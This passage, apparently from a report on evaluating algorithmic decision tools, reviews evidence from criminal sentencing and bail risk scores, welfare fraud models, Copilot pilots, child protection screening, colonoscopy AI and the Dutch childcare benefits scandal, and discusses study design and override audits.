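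In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) used both the cutoff and a comparison over time. Judges were six percentage points more likely to incarcerate offenders just above the cutoff than those just below it, and gave them sentences about 23% longer. Age, race, criminal record and type of offence did not change abruptly at the cutoff, which makes it unlikely that officials had manipulated the scores.

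The score clearly influenced judges but did not reduce incarceration. Stevenson and Doleac compared nonviolent offenders eligible for the score with offenders who weren't, in the two years before and after its introduction, and found no net change in how many went to jail or prison or for how long. The likely explanation is that judges were more lenient with some offenders whose box was ticked but treated an empty box as a reason to sentence others more harshly.

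The researchers also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Their main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years, though some other measures suggested a small fall.

Judges followed the recommendation for an alternative punishment in only 44% of cases. They departed from the score most clearly for young offenders. Those under 23 were six to seven percentage points more likely to avoid incarceration than older offenders with the same score and recommended sentence. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so an evaluator who assessed these overrides only by predictive accuracy would call many of them mistakes. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, and the judges were probably applying that principle knowingly.

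The score still raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by four percentage points relative to older offenders. In a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young offenders' sentences.

The results on race are less clear. Statewide, the gap between Black and white offenders' sentences didn't change measurably, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a rise of about 12% in Black offenders' sentences relative to white offenders'. In the half of courts where judges responded most to the cutoff, Black offenders' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white offenders', partly because Black offenders had higher scores. Judges were also about three percentage points less likely to spare a high-scoring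 Black offender than a white offender with the same score. The abstract of another 2019 version, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reports a similar racial difference in how often judges followed the leniency recommendations. In the later analysis, the racial difference among low-scoring offenders was not statistically significant, so the evidence for that claim is weak.

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a separate analysis of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, which found markedly less jail time for low-risk offenders and continuing discrimination against Black offenders. The first finding does not necessarily contradict Stevenson and Doleac, because total jail time can stay the same if low-risk offenders spend less time in jail and others spend more.

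The score's influence faded. The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods the researchers couldn't distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk offenders who received an alternative punishment fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Training and novelty may have drawn attention to the score at first, or judges may have tried it and found it uninformative. One Virginia judge who disregarded the score said, "I also don't go to psychics." A two-year trial would have given a misleading forecast of the following decade, because it would have measured the score when its influence was greatest.

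Virginia's experience also shows why evaluators sometimes need to study a whole institution. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions there come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors can see the score while they negotiate. An experiment that varied only what the judge saw at sentencing would have missed any effect on those negotiations. Stevenson and Doleac's comparison includes any such effect. It also includes the roughly 30% of apparently eligible offenders for whom nobody completed the worksheet.

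The state also introduced a separate score for sex offenders. A high score allowed judges to exceed the usual maximum sentence, while a low score had no formal effect. Yet after the score was introduced, the chance of incarceration for people convicted of rape fell by five percentage points and their sentences became about 24% shorter. Several judges suggested to the researchers that a low score gives judges some protection, because they can point to it if the offender commits another crime.

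### Bail in Kentucky

Albright found evidence for the same explanation in Kentucky, where a law of June 2011 added a recommendation to a risk score without changing how the score was calculated. Judges already had access to the score, which ranged from 0 to 24 and which court staff reported to them by phone as low, moderate or high risk. The law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, which was 90% of cases. If judges cared only about the prediction, the recommendation should have made little difference.

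The recommendation made a large difference. Albright analysed about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013, using high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, as the comparison. Bail without money became 15 percentage points more common for defendants who did get one, up from 31%. The increase was about as large for people facing minor charges with a score of 0, whom any judge would already have recognised as low risk. Albright suggests in an interview with McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". The data are consistent with this account but don't directly measure what judges feared.

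Comparing people on either side of a cutoff can also mislead, as it could have in Kentucky. Under the new law, defendants who scored 13 got the recommendation and those who scored 14 did not. The rate of release without money bail was 12.7 percentage points higher just below the cutoff than just above it. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, so a researcher with data only from after the law might have wrongly attributed all of it to the recommendation. Judges heard "moderate" for a score of 13 and "high" for a score of 14, and defendants just above the cutoff were also more likely to have a felony conviction. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 points.

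Even that figure may be slightly too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimated how often judges had been considering it by looking at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already considered the risk level in about 80% of cases. With this correction, the effect of the recommendation at the upper cutoff is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, compared with a starting rate of 16%.

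Judges made more lenient bail decisions under the law, but Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by only four percentage points. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the advice. Judges' overrides of the advice account for much of the difference, and some defendants who were spared money bail would have paid it and been released anyway.

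Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) covers more than a million Kentucky cases and also reports that missed hearings and pretrial crime increased along with releases. The changes in bail setting then faded as judges returned to their old habits. Albright's data end two years after the law, so they may reflect its effect near its peak.

Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for different trends in different regions. The adjustment matters because regions took up the reform unevenly. If judges in mostly white counties follow lenient advice more often than judges elsewhere, the statewide gap between Black and white defendants widens even if every judge treats both groups alike. Whether to adjust depends on the question. The adjusted figure is better evidence about discrimination by individual judges, but it leaves out the benefits that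 Black defendants missed because their counties ignored the reform.

### What reviews of these studies conclude

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise two reviews of research on risk tools in criminal justice. Most of that research compares outcomes before and after adoption or between similar groups. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) pooled 22 observational studies and found less incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and less reoffending (odds ratio 0.85). An odds ratio of 0.63 would lower an incarceration rate of 40% to about 30%, and one of 0.85 would lower a reoffending rate of 30% to about 27%.

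Ten fewer people incarcerated out of every 100 would be a considerable achievement, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small. The quality of the evidence is a better reason for caution. Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias and rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Courts often adopt a risk tool as part of a wider effort to jail fewer people, and a simple before-and-after comparison attributes the effect of the whole effort to the tool. Virginia's lack of any net reduction and the null result of the randomised trial in Dane County make it more likely that the pooled figures are too favourable.

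Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence that the tools affected racial and ethnic groups differently. They too reported a shortage of high-quality studies, so this finding is much weaker than evidence that the tools affect these groups equally.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Schools have used risk scores for years without anyone randomising their use. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts which pupils are likely to leave school without graduating and sorts pupils into risk categories so that staff can offer help early. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo et al., 2023) evaluated the system with nearly a decade of data. The predictions were accurate in the sense that pupils with higher risk scores dropped out more often.

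To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared pupils whose scores fell just above or just below a category boundary. They estimated that the system might have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but could not rule out that it had no benefit. This comparison also can't measure benefits shared by all pupils in a school, for example if a head teacher hired another counsellor because of the warnings.

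The researchers then asked whether schools needed individual scores at all. Dropouts were so concentrated in particular schools and districts that directing help to those places would have worked about as well as selecting individual pupils. An evaluator who compared the system only with doing nothing would have missed this cheaper alternative.

### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Professionals who use an AI every day may get worse at working without it. A trial that randomises patients won't normally detect this. If the same doctors treat both groups, a loss of skill lowers their performance with the patients they treat without the AI, which makes the AI look better than it is.

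The *International AI Safety Report* cites evidence that doctors who have used AI detect fewer tumours when they then work without it. This evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI that highlights suspicious areas improves detection in the short run. Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which it raised this rate, from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial of 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% in a trial of 1,058.

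*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the starting rate. The 19 doctors were experienced, so the drop was not due to trainees failing to learn.

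But the study has no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, so anything else that changed over those months could have contributed. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, and busier doctors may search less carefully. The mix of patients may also have changed in ways that the researchers' adjustment for age and sex did not capture.

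The results of the examinations with AI add to the doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a higher rate than they achieved without it in the same months but a lower one than before AI was introduced. Perhaps they lost so much skill that AI couldn't make up for it. It seems at least as likely that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or that the extra workload affected every examination.

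A loss of skill is still plausible, and a doctor who has stopped searching systematically because the software usually draws a box would be a risk whenever the software failed. Sánchez, who reviewed the research in October 2026, treats the Polish result as a signal and concludes that evidence of this kind does not establish how large or lasting the effect is. The Polish study is the only one of the nine main studies he appraises that looks at whether professionals keep their skills.

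A better study would measure unaided detection over the same months at centres with AI and at centres still waiting for it. If detection fell by six percentage points at the centres with AI and by four at those still waiting, the AI would account for about two points of the fall. Researchers would also need to follow the doctors for longer than three months and test whether a period of working without AI restored their performance. Centres that introduce AI in stages could collect this information with little extra effort by setting aside some examinations without AI from the start.

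### When the model changes during the study

The longer a study runs, the more likely it is that someone will replace the AI before it ends. Suppose two clinics start in January with a model that prevents two errors in every 100 visits. In April the supplier replaces it with one that prevents five, and two more clinics start in May. The researchers see the benefit grow and may conclude that clinicians are learning to use the tool. If they instead report one average for the whole study, it won't match the effect of either model.

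Even simple scores are revised over time. Kentucky changed how it calculated its score in March 2011, so Albright could use less than three months of data from before the law, and the estimate of the gap at the cutoff was much less precise for that period than for the period after the law. Stevenson and Doleac's main analysis leaves out six judicial circuits where Virginia had tested a different version of its score. In 2013 the state removed employment and marital status from the score, and the researchers found no change in incarceration or racial disparities. This result is weak evidence about whether the revision made the score fairer, because judges were hardly responding to the score by then.

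A new tool can also alter the data researchers use to compare cases. Virginia began using the sex offender score in the formula for recommended sentences in sexual assault cases. The recommended sentence was one of the researchers' main ways of adjusting for the seriousness of a crime, but it was no longer comparable before and after the change. They had to drop the sexual assault cases and study only rape.

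The simplest protection against a mid-study update is to freeze the model until the study ends. The results then apply to a single version, but that version may be obsolete by the time they are published, and keeping it may be hard to justify to patients if a safer one exists. Where the supplier allows it, a better solution is to roll out the update in random order too, so that for a few weeks some sites have the new version and others the old. Researchers can also run the old version in the background on the same cases, without showing anyone its output, to see how often the two versions disagree.

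All of these methods depend on good records. For every case, the log should include the exact version of the model, its instructions and settings, any cutoff that turns a score into advice, and what appeared on the professional's screen. Kentucky's records don't show whether a judge heard the risk level, so Albright had to infer the 80% figure. Each site should also record when staff actually began using the tool, when they had training and when the system was down, because a planned start date can be wrong by months.

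The most useful step is to run the model silently on ordinary cases before the rollout. Virginia had no scores for people sentenced before 2002, so Stevenson and Doleac had to estimate from other records who would have counted as high or low risk. With silent scores like those in Dane County, evaluators can compare decisions about the same kinds of people before and after staff see the advice, and check whether staff were already making the decisions the AI would have recommended.

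## Pilots and studies of staff at work

Many organisations run a pilot before a full rollout. A benefits office can learn within weeks that a tool adds ten minutes to every claim, that half the staff have stopped opening it, or that it flags far too many people. A simulated test would probably miss these problems.

Pilots are much worse at detecting rare errors. If a tool makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 cases, a pilot of 500 cases has about a 61% chance of containing none. As a rule of thumb, when no mistakes occur in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. After a pilot of 1,500 cases with no serious mistakes, the true rate could therefore still be one in 500. For a group that makes up 5% of those cases, the pilot covers only 75 people, and the rate could be one in 25. A few months is also too short to show whether a change will last. Virginia's judges, for example,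 gradually lost interest in their risk score.

An organisation should settle four things before a pilot starts. It needs a comparison group that keeps working without the tool, because caseloads and staff change from month to month and those changes could be mistaken for the tool's effects. It should name the outcomes it will judge the tool by, so that nobody picks the flattering ones afterwards. It should decide which groups to report separately and check that each will contain enough people. It should also write down a rule for stopping, such as a maximum number of wrongly investigated applicants, before anyone's reputation depends on the result.

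### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam prepared its welfare pilot more carefully than most cities do. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants but reject a higher share of those it investigated. It also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to outperform caseworkers.

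Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 facts, excluding gender and ethnic background. It sent every application scoring above 0.56 to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. Wrongly flagging an application could therefore harm the applicant even if the city eventually approved it.

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show why the city had to choose a definition of bias.

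| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who didn't merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse under the model by the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse by the last, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Applicants with a non-Western nationality fared worst by that measure, with a rate almost twice that of Western applicants. The caseworkers' old process had different biases. It wrongly selected women more often than men, and Dutch applicants slightly more often than non-Dutch ones.

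To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among applicants who merited investigation, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the reverse among those who did not. On the old applications, most of the nationality gap disappeared, but the gap in how often flags were mistaken grew. A gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct, also grew.

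From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. Wrong flags were now 22% more common for women than for men, and more common for Dutch than for non-Dutch applicants. Investigations mostly increased, but an investigation was about as likely as before to find something. In late November the city shelved the project.

Investigations probably rose because the cutoff of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half the cases in the training data merited investigation, whereas the old process had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. A higher cutoff could have prevented the rise. Nobody has explained the reversed bias as convincingly. The applicants may have changed since 2022, or the reweighting may have overcorrected. Some of the difference could also be chance, since there were only three months of applications.

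The city also had no comparison group, because Smart Check replaced the old screening for every application. Nobody could tell whether caseworkers would have treated that summer's applicants any better. Sending a random third of applications through the old process would have shown this. The figures are also somewhat uncertain, because the city couldn't fully reproduce its earlier results and admitted that staff used subjective judgement in deciding which applications merited investigation.

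The pilot still worked as a test. The City of Amsterdam had written in its public register of algorithms that it would decide afterwards whether the new way of working was better for its citizens. It had stated aims that the model could fail to meet, and it stopped when the model did not meet them.

### Microsoft Copilot in the British civil service

Most office pilots use less ambitious measures. From 30 September to 31 December 2024, the UK government gave 20,000 employees Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts, summarises and answers questions inside Word, Outlook and other programs. IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver* quotes the headline findings that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day and that 82% would not want to go back to working without it. *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains* (Werner, 2025) notes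 that the 26 minutes was reported by the civil servants themselves.

People are poor at estimating how long a task would have taken if done another way. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) used the same kind of self-report but then checked it. The department gave out 1,000 licences, about 70% to volunteers and 30% to randomly chosen staff. About 300 recipients kept usable diaries, recording each task, the time it took and the time they thought it would have taken without Copilot.

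The evaluators counted the time as lost if the person had thrown away Copilot's output or had done the task only because Copilot was there. This changed the average result for generating an image from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of 0.5 hours, and reduced the saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6.

The evaluators also watched six Copilot users and five non-users do assigned tasks. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot marked the work, scoring accuracy from 1 to 5.

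| Task | Saving reported in diaries | Observed time, with / without Copilot | Accuracy, with / without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports or research | 0.8 hours | 12:37 / 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 0.2 hours | 7:30 / 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 |
| Presentations | None | 10:47 / 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 |
| Data analysis | 0.6 hours | 25:01 / 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 |

The sample was so small that one skilled spreadsheet user could have produced the result in the last row. But the table does show problems that may not show up in diaries. People reported saving time on data analysis, yet the observed users were slower and less accurate at it. Copilot users made presentations much faster, but the presentations were much worse.

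According to usage records, licence holders in the department averaged 1.14 Copilot actions per working day. If they were typical of the wider trial, each action would have to save about 23 minutes to add up to 26 minutes a day. That is plausible for summarising a long meeting but hard to believe for an email. The department found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity, though it had collected little data on the question.

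Neither evaluation measured the quality of decisions about people. The public-sector evaluation from 2026 that came closest seems to be the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*. It covered 3,549 staff in a trial that ran until March 2025, surveyed a comparison group as well as users, and included the quality of work among its aims. This design is better than surveying only users. But surveys and interviews can't establish whether an official was right to refuse a benefit, because that requires checking the file again.

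### What observers learn at the desk

Interviews can suggest why staff make little use of a tool, whereas someone with only the usage records might assume they weren't interested. In the Department for Business and Trade, some staff used Copilot less than they could have because they weren't sure which information was too sensitive to enter, and others held back when their managers seemed hesitant.

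Shadowing staff takes much longer than asking them about their work, but it doesn't depend on what they choose to mention. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, spent eight months in an American child welfare agency that served about 900 families. They attended 55 meetings, held 20 interviews and followed four algorithms in daily use, including ones for the risk of sex trafficking and the stability of foster placements. They concluded that an algorithm can support caseworkers' judgement only if the agency's resources, training and rules support it too. An evaluator who studied only how caseworkers used the algorithms would have missed much of this. A study of one agency can't show how often this support is missing, and staff may behave differently with a researcher in the room.

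### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The most closely studied example of staff using a risk score at work is the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Since August 2016, hotline staff have been shown a score from 1 to 20 for reports that mainly allege neglect. The highest-risk reports are labeled "mandatory screen-in", but staff can still close them without an investigation if a supervisor approves.

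*An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (Associated Press, 2022) reports that for more than two years a technical fault sometimes produced wrong scores. Some database queries returned zeros for families that had a history. The fault in effect introduced errors into real child protection work, which no researcher could ethically have done deliberately.

De-Arteaga and colleagues' *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Staff investigated 66% of the reports that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. They showed no such clear tendency to correct scores that were too high,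 except at the top of the scale. Staff therefore seem to have done more to protect children whose risk the tool understated from its mistakes than families whose risk it overstated.

The study shows that staff were using information besides the score, but the 57% is not a rate of overreliance. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what a working tool would have calculated, and an allegation can justify an investigation whatever the score. No one knows how many of these families staff would have investigated without a label.

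It probably helped that staff could still open the original records, which were correct even when the score was wrong, and that they had learned the job before the score existed. People hired since then may be less able to spot errors in it.

### The dispute over racial gaps

Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues reported in 2022 that Allegheny's staff had reduced a racial disparity in the algorithm. The county objected to their data, in which one child could appear under several identity numbers, and sent a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022). The table shows the share of children in each group whose reports led, or would have led, to an investigation.

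| Who decided | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Stapleton and colleagues emphasise the difference of about 11 points between the last two rows. The county's human services director, Erin Dalton, told the Associated Press that this was a "hypothetical scenario" because the county would never let the tool decide alone. She is right, and for judging whether the county should have introduced the tool, the relevant comparison is between the first and last rows, which show almost no change.

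Still, the simulation indicates what might happen if managers pressed staff to follow the score more closely. The simulated rule would have selected about 59% of these children for investigation, compared with the staff's 47%. That difference might explain some of the wider gap, but probably not all of it, because the gap would still have been 11.7 points if the tool had selected only the reports it labelled mandatory, a much smaller number.

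The corrected data did reverse one result. In the original analysis the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than staff using it, and in the new one it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues now think it's impossible to tell from the data which was better. Accuracy here meant predicting foster care placements, so the selective labels problem would have made either answer doubtful.

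Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) view the tool more favourably in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. They call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical" and instead compare referrals before and after the tool was introduced, using data from 2010 to 2020. They estimate that the tool narrowed the gap in investigations, initially 11 percentage points, by 3.3 points. The gap in how often the county removed children from home within three months narrowed by 1.7 points, or roughly half.

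Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan developed the tool. An earlier unpublished analysis by the developers, which the county gave the Associated Press, found no significant effect on the gap in investigations. An evaluation that the county commissioned from Stanford also found no "large or consistent" racial differences in outcomes, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023). The newer study has strengths, though. For removals, it could use a comparison group, the reports that the law requires the county to investigate, and the result was similar. More than half of Allegheny's referrals involve a Black child, against 4% of the children in the Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills, so the newer study's results are less likely to be due to chance.

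The two research groups disagree less than they appear to, because the racial gap can be smaller for staff using the tool than for the tool alone, and also slightly smaller than it was before staff had the tool. The evidence that the tool widened the gap is weak, and the evidence that it narrowed the gap comes mainly from one study. That study found the effects concentrated among high-risk reports, where the mandatory label applies. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* examines how a tool's design choices can act as policy decisions, and the cutoff for that label appears to be one such choice.

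### How to read an override log

The Associated Press reports that Allegheny's staff disagreed with the score about a third of the time. An organisation can usually get such a figure from its override log, which records each suggestion and what the professional did with it. If the organisation then checks who was right, it may review only the overrides and miss the mistaken suggestions that staff accepted. Under Allegheny's rule, for example, a supervisor reviews a mandatory report when a worker wants to reject the label.

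Suppose a benefits office logs 10,000 yes-or-no suggestions, of which staff accept 9,200 and override 800. Reviewers re-judge a random sample of 400 accepted suggestions and find that 24 were wrong, or 6%. They also re-judge 200 overrides and find that staff were right in 120. Scaled up to the whole log, the results are:

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staff accepted | 8,648 | 552 |
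| Staff overrode | 320 | 480 |

An audit of overrides alone would have found 320 bad decisions and missed 552. The full table also shows that the AI made 1,032 mistakes and staff caught 480 of them, about 47%, which could not be worked out from the 8% override rate. The figure of 552 is a rough estimate because the sample included only 400 accepted cases, and the true number could be anywhere from about 340 to 770.

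The reviewers should see the file as it stood when the case was decided, but not the AI's suggestion or the original decision, because they may defer to the AI too. Two reviewers should judge some of the cases independently, to show how often competent people disagree. If a group makes up 5% of cases, a random sample of 400 will contain only about 20 of its members, so the office should draw extra cases from that group and give its cases less weight in the overall total.

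The office could estimate how many of the 552 are cases of overreliance by hiding the suggestion in a small random share of cases and having reviewers judge those decisions too. It should also record whether staff opened the file before accepting, and allow "no time to check" as a reason, because otherwise staff will pick whichever reason is quickest to select.

### Workload, targets and the fear of being sued

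Earlier research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that complex tasks and time pressure increase overreliance, and that having to answer for a decision reduces it. Staff in Allegheny faced similar pressures. Dalton described them making about 14,000 to 16,000 of these decisions a year on "incredibly imperfect information". Rittenhouse and colleagues add that hotline staff never learned what happened to the families, at least before the tool was introduced, so they had little chance to improve.

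Workload also affects what an override means. Allegheny investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because that was as many as it could manage. A worker who closes a high-scoring report may think the score is wrong, or may think another family needs the visit more. Targets can also distort the override rate. If a manager treats more than ten overrides a month as a sign of poor performance, staff will save theirs for the tool's worst mistakes, and the falling rate will look like growing confidence in the tool.

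Doctors also have to think about lawsuits. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) reported on experiments with mock jurors published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 and *Nature Health* in March 2026. In the 2025 experiment, more than 1,300 members of the public judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when a radiologist missed a brain bleed, just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient if nobody mentioned AI. The share was 50% if an AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% if the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. When the radiologist missed a cancer that the AI had found, 78.7% sided with the patient. Telling jurors how often the AI made mistakes made them more lenient towards the radiologist.

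The *Nature Health* experiment used the same brain bleed and 282 mock jurors. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of the jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, with the AI's warning already on it. That fell to 53% when the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the warning. A busy department may not have time for the second reading. AJMC (2026) notes that the experiment can't predict real verdicts or show whether reading twice would help when the AI misses the abnormality.

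American juries may not be alone in penalizing professionals who disagree with an AI. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked American and German adults, and 248 German physicians, to judge a doctor whose cancer patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, all three groups thought it less reasonable to reject the advice than to accept it. The physicians, who stood in for the experts German courts appoint, on average rated rejecting it 5.3 out of 7 and accepting it 6.0. When the AI had recommended a non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting the advice got similar ratings.

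These experiments measure how people judge doctors, not how doctors respond, but they describe a lopsided incentive. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses an AI's warning may face a jury, while one who follows a false alarm has usually only ordered an unnecessary scan. Michael Bernstein, who led the juror studies, worries that this will lead to more such scans. A hospital could check for this effect by having reviewers re-judge the accepted warnings and accepted all-clears in its log separately. If radiologists accept a much larger share of the AI's false alarms than of its missed abnormalities, fear of a lawsuit is one possible reason, and more training in how the AI works is unlikely to remove that fear.

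## Investigations of public systems that caused harm

Pilot and workplace studies need an organisation's cooperation, and they usually end before anyone has challenged a decision in court. Public inquiries, auditors and journalists often start with people who say a system has already harmed them, then investigate who designed it, who knew about its faults and why nobody stopped it.

An inquiry with legal powers can obtain evidence that an experiment cannot. The royal commission on Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts, received over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). It could examine what officials had told each other, what pressure they were under to save money and what happened to people who disputed a debt.

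Investigations can't show what share of public systems cause harm, because investigators choose systems where they already suspect that something has gone wrong. They may also overlook systems whose victims never complained. And they rarely have a comparison group that went without the software, so it is hard to separate the software's effect from that of a harsh law or a careless office.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

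Dutch tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Most were from low-income families, and the scandal brought down the government. Toeslagen, the tax office's benefits department, paid childcare benefit in advance and later recovered any excess. From April 2013 to November 2019, it used a risk model to choose which new applications and changes staff should check before payment.

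The finance ministry described the model to parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Staff trained it on applications that earlier checks had found to be correct or incorrect. It learned which features, such as a long distance between home and nursery, were more common among the incorrect ones, and gave each a weight. Every month it scored all pending applications from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for.

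One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Applicants without it got a higher score, and those with dual nationality counted as Dutch. The ministry says nationality was included because a criminal gang had claimed benefits in the names of Bulgarians registered at Dutch addresses, and because staff had found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality. Toeslagen removed the input for childcare benefit in October 2018, but only because it no longer helped to predict errors. In *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled that its use had been unlawful and discriminatory.

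The caseworkers who checked the selected applications saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection. Hiding a score can protect reviewers from automation bias, but without the reason, these caseworkers couldn't tell parents what was in doubt or judge whether the selection was justified. They could apply the law correctly to every file and still treat people unequally, because the model determined whose files they checked.

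Even a check that found nothing could harm families, because new applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment. Toeslagen could also wrongly cut the benefit if parents didn't send the requested documents or if it failed to record them properly. The ministry acknowledges that small mistakes often led to large repayment demands because the law was so strict. Toeslagen labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence and refused them a repayment plan based on what they could afford, so they had to repay everything even if their income was too low.

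The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights measured who bore these burdens, using data on everyone who received childcare benefit in 2014 and 2018. The table, from its study *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, shows how many times as often each measure affected people of foreign origin as people of Dutch origin.

| Measure | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
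| Selection by the risk model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Investigation by the CAF anti-fraud team | 16.10 | Team disbanded |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |

These ratios are strong evidence of unequal treatment, but they don't show how many of the selected applications were correct, or what the ratios would have been without the model. The CAF team, which looked for organised fraud through childcare agencies, had an even larger disparity than the model. The institute concluded that there was enough evidence to presume indirect discrimination, so in individual complaints the tax office now has to prove that it did not discriminate.

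Removing the nationality input earlier would probably not have closed the gap. The institute compared people by origin, and many people of foreign origin are Dutch citizens, whom the model treated as Dutch. The Tweede Kamer's parliamentary inquiry report *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) mentions another input that could stand in for origin, the age of a person's citizen service number, which indicates roughly when an immigrant arrived.

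Official accounts of the system changed several times. In July 2017 the tax office told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of Toeslagen conceded that this answer had not been entirely complete. In December 2021 the government told parliament that CAF fraud investigations within Toeslagen had not used the model. It corrected this in April 2022, explaining that a team involved in starting those investigations had received the model's scores. The caseworkers who checked applications never saw the scores.

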